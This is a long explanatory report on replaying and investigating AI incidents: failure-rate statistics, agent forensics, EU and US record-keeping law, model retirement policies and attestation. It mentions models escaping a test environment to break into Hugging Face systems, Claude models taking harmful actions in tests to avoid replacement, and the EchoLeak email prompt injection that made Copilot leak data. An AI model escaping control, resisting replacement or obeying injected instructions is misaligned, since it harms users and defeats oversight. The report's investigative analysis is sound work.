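Replaying an incident requires the old weights, the complete input and, unless the temperature was zero, the seed. With these, a court-appointed expert could check a company's statement that a particular archived version wrote a particular answer. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a check for cases where the auditor has no copy of the model. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, then requires the provider to prove how it computed the answers. The check tolerates rounding differences but covers only the requests the auditor selects, so it can't identify the version behind an earlier incident unless the auditor happened to select the request involved.

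### How many runs

Exact reproduction can show that a particular version and input led to a particular answer, but not whether one customer in ten or one in a million would have received it. A regulator needs that failure rate to decide whether the old version was dangerous or whether the patch worked. To estimate it, investigators have to let the seed and the load vary as they did for customers, instead of holding them fixed as they do for exact reproduction.

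If a version fails with probability *p* in each independent run, the probability of at least one failure in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the number of runs, *n*, must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of failure in each run. This is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. A version that fails in 0.2% of runs therefore needs about 1,500 runs. Investigators who stop after 300 have a 55% chance of seeing no failures.

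By the same formula, 300 runs without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. A service that receives the question 100,000 times a day could still be giving up to about 1,000 harmful answers a day. A single clean run on a patched model is much weaker evidence, because if the old version failed 0.2% of the time and the patch did nothing, the run would still have a 99.8% chance of being clean.

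To show that the patch reduced the failure rate, investigators should run both versions. Suppose they run each the same number of times and see *k* failures, all on the old version. If the patch had no effect, each failure was equally likely to occur on either version, so the probability that all of them occurred on the old one is (½)^*k*. This is 6.25% for four failures and 3.1% for five, so they need at least five to meet the usual 5% threshold.

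| Failure rate of the old version | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Runs on each version for an 80% chance of showing that a complete fix worked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 135 |
| 1% | 299 | about 670 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | about 3,400 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 67,000 |

The last column assumes that the patch removes the failure entirely. If it only halves a 0.2% failure rate, investigators need roughly 20,000 runs on each version to have the same chance of detecting the improvement.

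Running a short question 3,400 times takes little compute, but a person or program has to judge the answers. If the real failure rate is about 0.2% and an automatic judge wrongly marks 0.2% of harmless answers as harmful, it will report about as many false failures as real ones. The same errors on the patched version will make a complete fix look partial. People therefore need to read at least the answers that the judge marks as harmful. They should also read a sample of the others, because a judge that misses real failures makes both versions look safer than they are.

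Failure rates can also help establish a cause. In the invented pharmacy case, suppose the old assistant gives the wrong answer about ibuprofen in 9% of runs, and in 1% once the engineer removes the outdated leaflet. At least eight of every nine wrong answers then depended on the leaflet. This is strong evidence that the leaflet caused the customer's wrong answer, but not proof, because hers could have been one that would have been wrong anyway. If the provider had logged the seed and run a deterministic server, the engineer could rerun her exact request without the leaflet and see whether the answer changed.

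### Agents and the OpenClaw study

Replay is harder for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. An agent may draw on memories of earlier conversations, read web pages and use outside services, all of which can change after an incident even if the model and software do not. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that looks up a customer's orders but sometimes gives generic advice because the order service limits how many requests the agent can make. An investigator who replays this failure while the service is responding normally may get good advice every time.

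Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied the traces an agent leaves by testing OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and can send email, control a browser and edit files. It relies on a language model, often hosted elsewhere, to make decisions. The researchers installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time and saved a copy of the disk after each. They then compared successive copies to see which files each action had created or changed.

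| Part of the incident | What survived on disk | What was missing or unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Messages, uploaded files, and transcripts of sessions the user had deleted | The full text that the model received at each step |
| Actions | Tool calls with their inputs and results, and the history of scheduled tasks | Runtime logs more than 24 hours old |
| Configuration | The model's name, changes of model, and backups of earlier settings | The full tool descriptions sent to the model |
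| Memory | Current memory files, and changes the agent made to them | Changes the user made directly |
| Reasoning | Whatever the model's provider returned | The original reasoning, where the provider returned only a summary |

An investigator could often use these records to establish what the agent did and which message or scheduled task prompted it. Explaining why the agent did it is harder, because OpenClaw does not save the input it assembles for the model from instructions, memory files and conversation history. An investigator can only approximate that input from the backups and transcripts. Even a complete summary of the model's reasoning may leave out what influenced its decision.

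Switching the agent back on can destroy evidence, as with the driving computer in Benavides. When OpenClaw starts up, it deletes logs more than 24 hours old. These logs can contain lists of the tools available to the model, which investigators may not find elsewhere. Investigators should therefore work on a copy of the disk.

Gruber and Hilgert held constant every variable they could control, but OpenClaw still behaved differently in repeated runs. When they asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check regularly. An investigator who finds no scheduled task therefore can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. Gruber and Hilgert attribute the variation to sampling, to small differences in the assembled input, and to outside services whose responses change over time. The configuration files and folder structure were the same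 in every run, while the model's reasoning, choice of tools and notes to itself varied.

OpenClaw keeps better records than some other systems. Gruber and Hilgert compare their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents. Investigators in that study recovered no structured record of tool calls. A study of ChatGPT's phone app found the model version in the conversation data, but none of the settings used to generate the answers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the OpenClaw study as an example of grey-box access. They extend its warning about variation to AI investigations in general, arguing that investigators may be unable to reproduce the behaviour even from well-preserved evidence.

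#### Replaying recorded tool results

Investigators can remove some of the variation by giving the agent the saved results of its tool calls instead of letting it contact the live services. This works until the agent makes a call it did not make during the incident, because there is no saved result for that call. Car crash simulations have the same problem. Once the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, as Uber's did in the Tempe re-simulation, the later sensor recordings no longer match its position. For a missing tool result, investigators have to build a substitute for the live service, and the outcome of the replay depends partly on how realistic the substitute is.

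Investigators can also start the replay partway through. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files after misreading an email. If it misreads the email in 5% of runs, and deletes the files in 20% of those, it deletes them in 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, of all runs. Investigators would need 299 runs from the beginning for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion, but only 14 if they started just after the misreading.

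The shorter experiment shows how likely the agent was to delete the files once it had misread the email, which helps explain the incident. Reporting the 20% as the agent's failure rate would greatly overstate the risk to other customers. The experiment also requires the model's input from just after the misreading. With OpenClaw, investigators would have to reconstruct that input from the transcript, the memory files and the configuration backups.

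## Legal duties to keep versions and to report changes

An investigator can replay an incident only if somebody kept the software version involved. The EU's AI Act, the code of practice for general-purpose models, the UN regulation on vehicle updates and the frontier AI laws of California and New York require companies to keep or file some records. The EU's revised product liability directive lets courts demand evidence. None of these rules expressly requires a company to keep a working copy of software it has replaced.

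### The rule against altering the system

Article 73 of the AI Act is the nearest that European AI law comes to the American rule on aircraft wreckage. It concerns serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, as well as safety components of certain products. An incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

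- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* (as amended to July 2026) requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to report and investigate the incident. Paragraph 6 requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

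Read literally, this restricts investigations but not repairs. An engineer who retrains a model to test a theory is investigating, but a company that patches a model to protect its customers could argue that it is not. The same paragraph weakens that defence, because it requires the provider's investigations to include "corrective action". If a corrective patch is part of the investigation, the provider must give notice before applying a patch that alters the system.

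The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) takes the broader view. Under the draft, a provider must give notice of any change that could impair the authorities' assessment. To decide whether a change qualifies, the provider should consider whether it alters components directly involved in the incident, such as through a software update, hardware replacement or configuration change. Overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files also count. On this reading, the rule covers an ordinary patch to the part that failed, whether the provider changes the weights, the system prompt or a filter.

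The Commission's draft guidance has little legal weight, and several of its lists end in placeholders. The Commission was supposed to issue the guidance by August 2025 but had not published a final version when the amendments to the Act appeared in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

#### A patch before the report

The wording leaves a possible gap, because the investigations in paragraph 6 come after the report, and providers have up to 15 days to report most incidents. A company that patched on the first day and reported on the fourteenth could argue that it had not altered the system during the period the rule covers.

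That argument has a weakness, because fifteen days is only the outer limit. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A company that rewrites a component to stop the harm presumably believes the component helped cause it. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report, so the company could send a short report at 23:25 and patch at 23:30. But a company might patch as a precaution before it has any view on the cause, and the text does not clearly forbid that.

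#### Notice without a copy

The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their approval, and the article sets no waiting period. An authority has seven days from the incident report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall or a ban on sales, but by then the patch may be a week old. A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, says the provider must report the incident to the authority of every member state where it occurred.

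Article 73 does not require the provider to keep a copy of the old version or to describe it in the notice. The aircraft rule, by contrast, requires anyone who has to move the wreckage to make a sketch or take photographs. A provider that patches the system five minutes after giving notice has complied with paragraph 6. An authority that reads the notice promptly could still ask the provider to save the old configuration, and the draft guidance calls for an answer within 24 hours.

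A provider could argue that it need not give notice of a patch to the live system if it has archived the whole deployed configuration, because the patch would then not affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft partly supports this, since one of its tests is whether the change affects the ability to reconstruct the events. A cautious provider would still both keep a copy and give notice, because breaches of the reporting duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

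### Who has to comply, and from when

Article 73 is formally in force, but until December 2027 there are arguably no systems for it to cover. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 73 is not among the exceptions. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the rules that define a high-risk system to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the delayed rules when lawmakers reached their provisional deal.

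The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that makes only small changes to an old system can therefore keep it outside the rule on alterations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Even then, Article 73 won't cover most of the incidents described so far. The draft guidance confirms that AI in motor vehicles falls outside it, because vehicles have their own legislation. The 2026 amendments also removed machinery, although the Commission must write equivalent requirements for it by August 2028. For medical devices, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The pharmacy's assistant in the invented case probably isn't high-risk, and if it counted as a medical device, a customer's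 bleeding would fall under medical device law.

Another gap arises when a company builds on someone else's model. Suppose that in 2028 a recruitment company sells a CV-screening tool that runs on a hosted model, and the tool starts rejecting nearly all applicants from one ethnic group. The recruitment company is the provider of the high-risk system, so it has to inform the authorities before changing the tool. The model's supplier has no such duty under Article 73. If the tool uses an alias and the supplier points that alias to a newer snapshot the next morning, the tool stops running the old version without any breach of paragraph 6.

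The recruitment company could close this gap by contract. Article 25(4), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the company to have a written agreement with its supplier on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could oblige the supplier to keep each snapshot for a set period. The amendments added fines for breaches of Article 25(4). The AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing the Act, may recommend model terms. A small company may still struggle to get such a clause from a large supplier, and it would have to ask for one before an incident occurred.

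### Logs, documents and retention orders

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act does not give that lifetime in years. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, interprets it as ending when the system is decommissioned.

Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must do the same. Data protection law can shorten the period. Six months is much longer than the 30 days after which the provider in the pharmacy case deleted its records, but an investigation can start even later. NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's cameras almost eleven months after the fatal crash of November 2023. The Act also has no general requirement that logs record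 which version produced each output.

Documents last longer, since providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. It has to identify the version and its relation to earlier versions, and describe the changes made during the system's life. In the recruitment case, an investigator arriving in 2033 could probably learn from these documents that the provider retrained its own ranking component before the incident, and what tests it ran, but could not use them to run the old component.

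In its published answers about the Act, the European Commission explains that models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems by themselves. Changing a model's weights therefore alters the system it belongs to, and Article 73 can require notice of the change. The duties to keep logs and technical documents do not cover the weights, because logs record what a system did and technical documents describe how the provider built it.

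#### The AI Office's new powers

The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office a stronger power. With some exceptions, the Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI systems built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. Under the new Article 75a, it can order a company to give it access to such a system. It can also require the company "to retain all data and documents" that the Office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. This power also covers systems that are not high-risk.

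Like the order X received over Grok, a retention order from the AI Office could plausibly cover weights, prompts and filter settings, but the Office would do better to name them in the order. A company that disobeys a retention order risks a fine. The amendments also provide for daily penalty payments, but retention is not expressly listed among the duties these payments enforce.

A retention order cannot recover what a company overwrote before the AI Office learned of the incident. It is also of limited use to victims, because the AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

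### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025. Article 55 has no equivalent of the rule on alterations, so a provider can change a model's weights before reporting the incident.

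In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that details what to report and when. A company that signs it agrees to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports identify the model, describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. The Commission's reporting template covers the same items, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

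Signatories to the code keep their incident records for at least five years. They also document each model and keep earlier versions of that documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. The code does not require them to keep earlier versions of the model itself. Its provisions on model weights are mainly about protecting them from theft.

The documentation form calls for evidence of the model's authenticity where it is available. The suggested evidence is a hash for a downloadable model and the web address of the service for a hosted one. The address is much weaker evidence, because the provider can replace the whole system without changing it.

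The code also requires a company to update its risk assessment before releasing a planned change that would materially undermine its earlier conclusion that a model's systemic risks were acceptable. The code covers risks such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. An update that made a chatbot more flattering, like the one in April 2025, might not have met that threshold.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not do so for future ones. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked, among other things, how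 many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The companies can answer these questions from documents, but someone would need the July models to find out whether the changed practices would have stopped them.

### UN Regulation No. 156

For cars, the main rule on update records is UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use it. Each software identification number relates to a particular UN regulation, such as the one on steering, so one car can have several. Inspectors can read the numbers through a standard electronic interface.

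For each update, the manufacturer must record and store:

- the configuration of the approved systems before and after the update, including hardware, software versions and relevant parameters
- for each identification number, a register of the relevant software before and after the update, with the hashes or other data needed to verify it
- the vehicles that the update was meant for, and confirmation that it was compatible with their last known configuration
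- the purpose of the update, the functions it might affect, and confirmation that it passed its tests

Everything on this list is documentation, including the description of the old software and its checksum. The regulation does not require the manufacturer to keep the software itself. A manufacturer could delete a release the day after replacing it and still comply, as long as its register was in order.

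The regulation's section on update records sets no retention period of its own. The general period for approval documents is ten years after production of the vehicle type ends, so documents for a model built until 2030 would have to be kept until 2040. Approval authorities and the technical services that test vehicles for them can ask to see the update records. The regulation doesn't give crash victims or independent researchers that right.

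These records would still have given NHTSA some of the information it had to request from Tesla, such as which versions came before and after a change. They would not show whether a particular car had installed an update, because the list contains the vehicles the update was intended for. China's recall rules are stricter on this point, since manufacturers there upload installation logs.

### The product liability directive

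The EU's revised product liability directive may give companies a stronger reason to keep old versions than any record-keeping rule. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving negligence, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Software counts as a product even if it runs on the provider's servers. Information alone does not count as a product, so a chatbot company might argue that the directive doesn't cover bad advice.

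#### Updates

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A car that was safe when built in 2027 can therefore become defective through an update installed in 2030, and the claimant needs to know what that update changed.

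A later, better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. However, courts must consider any recall or other safety intervention by the manufacturer, which could include a patch. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later fix to prove a defect.

#### Withheld evidence

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. For someone harmed by a hosted model, a saved transcript and a medical report might be enough. The court has to keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the directive does not exempt model weights. A court might let an expert query an archived version on the company's own servers, which would reveal much less than handing over the files.

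If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant does not have to show that the company meant to hide anything, whereas the harshest American penalties for lost data require proof of intent. The company can rebut the presumption, and the claimant must still prove the damage and its cause.

The outcome is less clear if the company deleted the version before anyone sued. The duty covers evidence "at its disposal", and a company could argue that a deleted model is no longer at its disposal. The directive contains no separate duty to preserve evidence, so the answer may depend on national procedural law. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. A missing version would add to that difficulty.

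Deleting the version could also hurt the company, because a test of the March 2028 software would often be its best evidence to rebut a presumption about that software. Claims can generally arise for ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, and a substantial modification starts a new period. A company that wants to be able to defend itself would have to keep its releases for about that long.

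### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report the incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but would not normally include a chatbot's wrong answer about two medicines.

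SB 53 does not require developers to keep versions of their models. Its retention rule requires a developer that redacts the safety documents it publishes to keep the full text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required more record-keeping than California's SB 53. Developers would have had to keep records of their safety tests for as long as a model was deployed and for five years afterwards, with enough detail for others to replicate the testing procedure. The bill did not require them to keep the model itself, which anyone would need to repeat the tests on the same version. Later amendments brought the act closer to SB 53 but did not add a duty to keep models.

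### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | What the company must keep | For how long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73(6) | A change that may affect the evaluation of a serious incident's causes | Nothing, but it must inform the authorities first | No period | The authorities receive the notice |
| AI Act, logs | Use of a high-risk system | Automatic logs under its control | At least six months | Provider or deployer, and authorities on request |
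| AI Act, technical documents | Putting a high-risk system on the market | Descriptions of the system, its versions and changes | Ten years | National authorities |
| AI Act, Article 75a | An order from the AI Office | The data and documents in the order, possibly including weights | As the order specifies | AI Office |
| Code of practice | A serious incident, or putting a covered model on the market | Incident records, and current and earlier model documentation | At least five years for incidents, ten for model documentation | AI Office |
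| UN Regulation No. 156 | A vehicle software update | Descriptions and checksums of the software before and after | Generally ten years after production ends | Approval authorities and their technical services |
| Product liability directive | A plausible claim in court | No advance duty, but it must disclose relevant evidence it has | No period, though claims can arise for 10 to 25 years | The court and the claimant, with protection for trade secrets |
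| California's SB 53 | Redacting a published safety document | The unredacted text, but no model version | Five years | The public sees only the redacted text |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | No model version, but it must report the incident | No period for versions | The state receives the report |

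## Model retirement and proposals for preserving deployed versions

Existing law mostly lets AI companies decide when to withdraw a model, how much warning to give, and whether to keep the files afterwards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all publish retirement policies for developers, but only Anthropic promises in its policy to keep the weights.

### Notice periods

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It also guarantees most of its current models about a year of service from release. If an incident happens late in that year, investigators may have only two months to query the model. Official investigations often start more than two months after the incident, as NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's cameras did.

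OpenAI gives developers at least six months' notice before retiring its main models, at least three months for specialised variants and image generators, and as little as two weeks for previews. It may retire a model faster if safety or compliance requires it. That exception is sensible, but it means the models OpenAI withdraws fastest may be the ones investigators most need to test. In October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down two dated GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027, including the one closest in date to the flattering update.

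Users of the ChatGPT app often get less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from the app 15 days before doing so. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, users had 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for the o3 model.

| Company | Minimum notice for developers | Access after retirement | Stated policy on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | None, except for Claude Opus 3 | Keeps them for at least the company's lifetime |
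| OpenAI | Six months, three months, or about two weeks | Dedicated capacity for some customers | None |
| Google Cloud | No general minimum | None | None |
| Amazon Bedrock | Six months, or 45 days for some newer models | By private arrangement with the model's provider | None |

Google Cloud describes retired models as "permanently deactivated", which could mean that Google has deleted them or only that it no longer serves them. Google also blocks new users from accessing a model starting a month before its retirement.

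#### Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon

Customers can sometimes still use a retired model through another company. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives a later final date of 27 November for Amazon's Canadian region, 221 days after Anthropic retired the model.

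An investigator could have used those extra months to test the model, but probably not by opening a new account shortly before Amazon removed it. Before removing a model, Amazon gives it "Legacy" status, which closes it to new customers. Existing customers may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days. In Canada this status began only on 15 October, so a regulator who knew the regional dates could apparently have signed up there almost six months after Anthropic retired the model. The tests would have provided evidence about the model's weights, but not about the filters and server software that Anthropic had used.

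Notice periods are not always reliable. Under its policy for older models, Amazon promises at least six months of Legacy status, but it scheduled only 34 days for Claude 3 Haiku in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers customers to each model's documentation for the notice period.

A provider can also remove a model's settings while keeping the model in service. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its programming interface released on 21 October 2026. An investigator using that version can't repeat an earlier request made at a temperature of 0.2, even if the model is still available.

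### Commitments to preserve weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released and every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on. The promise lasts for at least as long as Anthropic exists.

Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving retired models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse, so gentler retirement might reduce that risk. Anthropic also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have morally relevant preferences about their own retirement. Incident investigators would benefit from the same archive, although Anthropic did not mention this use.

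The promise may not cover every version that an investigator needs. GPT-4o's flattering update was in service for only four days and never had its own name. It is unclear whether Anthropic would count a Claude version withdrawn in a similar episode as a released model. *AI model history is being lost*, an essay on the website vale.rocks, argues that companies are not inclined enough to save each intermediate snapshot and often don't keep even the final one.

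Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app, and to developers on request. The company says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it chose this model for its distinctive character and its popularity with users and researchers. It has not promised the same for other models, although it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

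The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights an excellent first step that went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI is a post by Sam Altman, reported in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, Altman wrote that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for future historians. The post concerned one model and set no conditions for access.

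#### Escrow and public archives

If a company promises to preserve its models only for as long as it exists, investigators have no protection if it fails, and until then they depend on it for access. Escrow could address both problems. Software suppliers sometimes deposit their source code with an independent agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business. An AI company could deposit encrypted copies of its models with an agent, who would give access only if a court or regulator ordered it or the company closed. The agent would hold valuable files from several companies, so it would need security as good as theirs.

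Public archives are practical for models whose weights anyone can download. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record when and where they obtained such a model, and to store a copy that they can redistribute if the licence allows. Nobody outside the company that developed a closed model can store a copy of it.

### The cost of keeping a model usable

Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. By a rough calculation, storing models is much cheaper than serving them.

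A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, typical of ordinary cloud storage in 2025, it costs $46 a month to keep, or about $5,500 over ten years.

To answer questions without delay, the company has to hold the whole model in the memory of its processors. With 141 gigabytes of memory each, 16 processors are enough, with a little room to spare. If each costs an assumed $3 an hour, keeping them ready around the clock costs

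16 × $3 × 730 hours = $35,040 a month,

or about 760 times as much as storage. Actual prices vary, but even a fivefold error in either figure would leave a very large gap.

Investigators rarely need a model on standby. They could ask the company to load it for a day, which would cost $1,152 at the same price. At ten gigabytes per second, the weights would load in 200 seconds. Getting the old server software to work on whatever processors and drivers the company uses by then would probably be harder. The company would also need the filters, the system prompt and the settings, which Anthropic's commitment does not mention.

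A company can test its archive by occasionally restarting old models. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's article, *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, pointed out that running a model once a month would use negligible computing power, but that reinstalling the software it depends on might cost more. An hour a month on the 16 processors comes to $48, about the same as storage. If the company saved some prompts and answers while the model was in service, its engineers could use them to check that the restored model behaves like the original.

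### Proposals for access and disclosure

Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to give outsiders more of the evidence, and their proposals address different needs. Someone investigating a serious incident may need confidential access to everything, while customers and researchers may only need to know that a model has changed.

#### Investigator access

Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators should be able to examine the model version involved in a severe incident in the same runtime environment. They want companies to set up secure access programmes in advance. With help from the company's engineers, investigators could work on its premises or use an interface that gives them more access than ordinary customers have. They cite the testing of OpenAI's o1 model by British and American government institutes before its release as an example of such cooperation.

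Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a case study. Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public notices described the attack but not the details of Copilot's defences, so outsiders could not tell exactly why the attack had worked. Ezell and colleagues would want logs of the email and the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning, and a record of how Microsoft changed the defences. If investigators also had the old version, they could send many variants of the email to both versions and measure how much risk remained after the fix.

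Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. They also suggest longer periods for riskier agents, such as those that help with financial decisions or can buy things from a user's account. But they set no period for keeping the model version itself, and a company that has not kept it could not offer the access they propose.

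#### What to collect first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose collecting evidence in the order of their ranking by how fast it disappears, an established practice in computer forensics. The full ranking has nine layers:

1. Working memory on the AI processors
2. The complete input assembled for the model
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. The server's main memory
5. Logs
6. The document store
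7. Agents' saved actions and memories
8. The model's weights
9. The training data and its history

Investigators should start with the shortest-lived layer they can reach, even if a more durable one would be more informative. In practice, they can recover the first three layers only if someone was already recording them when the incident happened. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe recovering the first layer with current tools as largely aspirational.

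The list's order is a useful default, but a planned repair can change it. In the invented pharmacy case, the provider would keep its logs for 30 days, but staff planned to delete the leaflet from the document store that night. They should have copied the store first, even though logs come before it on the list. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their procedure on a collection of real investigations, and doing so might reveal other exceptions.

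#### Disclosure triggers

Laws often require companies to report "material" or "substantial" changes but don't define how large a change has to be. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more specific, each leading to a different duty.

| Trigger | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gains a dangerous ability, or refuses far fewer harmful requests | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
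| Drift | Its answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | The company changes a system prompt, filter, tool or routing rule | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o might not have triggered a full evaluation, because flattery is neither a dangerous ability nor a failure to refuse. It would probably have triggered the rule on drift if the fixed prompts had included messages from users seeking approval. A change to a filter like the one in the pharmacy case would trigger disclosure even if no test detected a difference. The regulator would then know what had changed and when, but would still need a copy of the old filter in order to test that filter.

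Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that someone has to choose the prompts and the limits, and that companies may tune their models to the tests. Rotating the prompts or keeping some private would help. They also propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest, because many companies' terms restrict benchmarking. One possible condition is that testers notify the provider within a set time. Notice after the test would be safer, because a provider notified beforehand could recognise the testers' questions.

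#### Lasting access for research

Michaelov and colleagues want providers of closed models to let users choose an exact version, to keep earlier versions available for a reasonable period, and to give assurances that they are doing both. They know of no provider that does all this. They don't specify the period, but it would need to be long enough for most comparisons researchers make in practice.

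The same analysis also shows that an old version is unnecessary for an existence proof, which shows only that something can happen and for which a closed model is sufficient. The customer's saved transcript, if genuine, proves that the pharmacy's assistant could give a dangerous answer. A researcher needs the old version to find out how often the assistant gave such answers or to compare it with the patched one.

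### How attestation works

Investigators who have access to an archived version still need to know that it is the one involved in the incident. Attestation could establish this without requiring them to trust the company's records. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the basic method. The variant below adds a timestamp and a record of the input, in line with Dehghantanha and Homayoun's broader definition.

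1. **List the parts.** Before launch, the provider computes a hash of each part of the configuration, such as the weights, the filter and the server program. It puts these hashes in a list and computes a hash of the whole list.
2. **Start the model.** The provider loads everything into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that is meant to stop other software from reading or altering what runs inside.
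3. **Certify the contents.** The hardware measures what the provider has loaded and issues a signed attestation report. The report ties that measurement to a public key, whose matching private key stays inside the protected area.
4. **Sign each answer.** The system uses the private key to sign the answer, the time and a hash of the complete input.
5. **Save the evidence.** The customer stores the answer, the signature and the report.
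6. **Check the signatures.** After an incident, an investigator verifies the report and then uses its public key to check the answer. If anyone has changed a single word, the check fails.
7. **Check the archive.** The investigator computes hashes of the files the company has kept and compares them with the original list. If they match, those files produced the answer.

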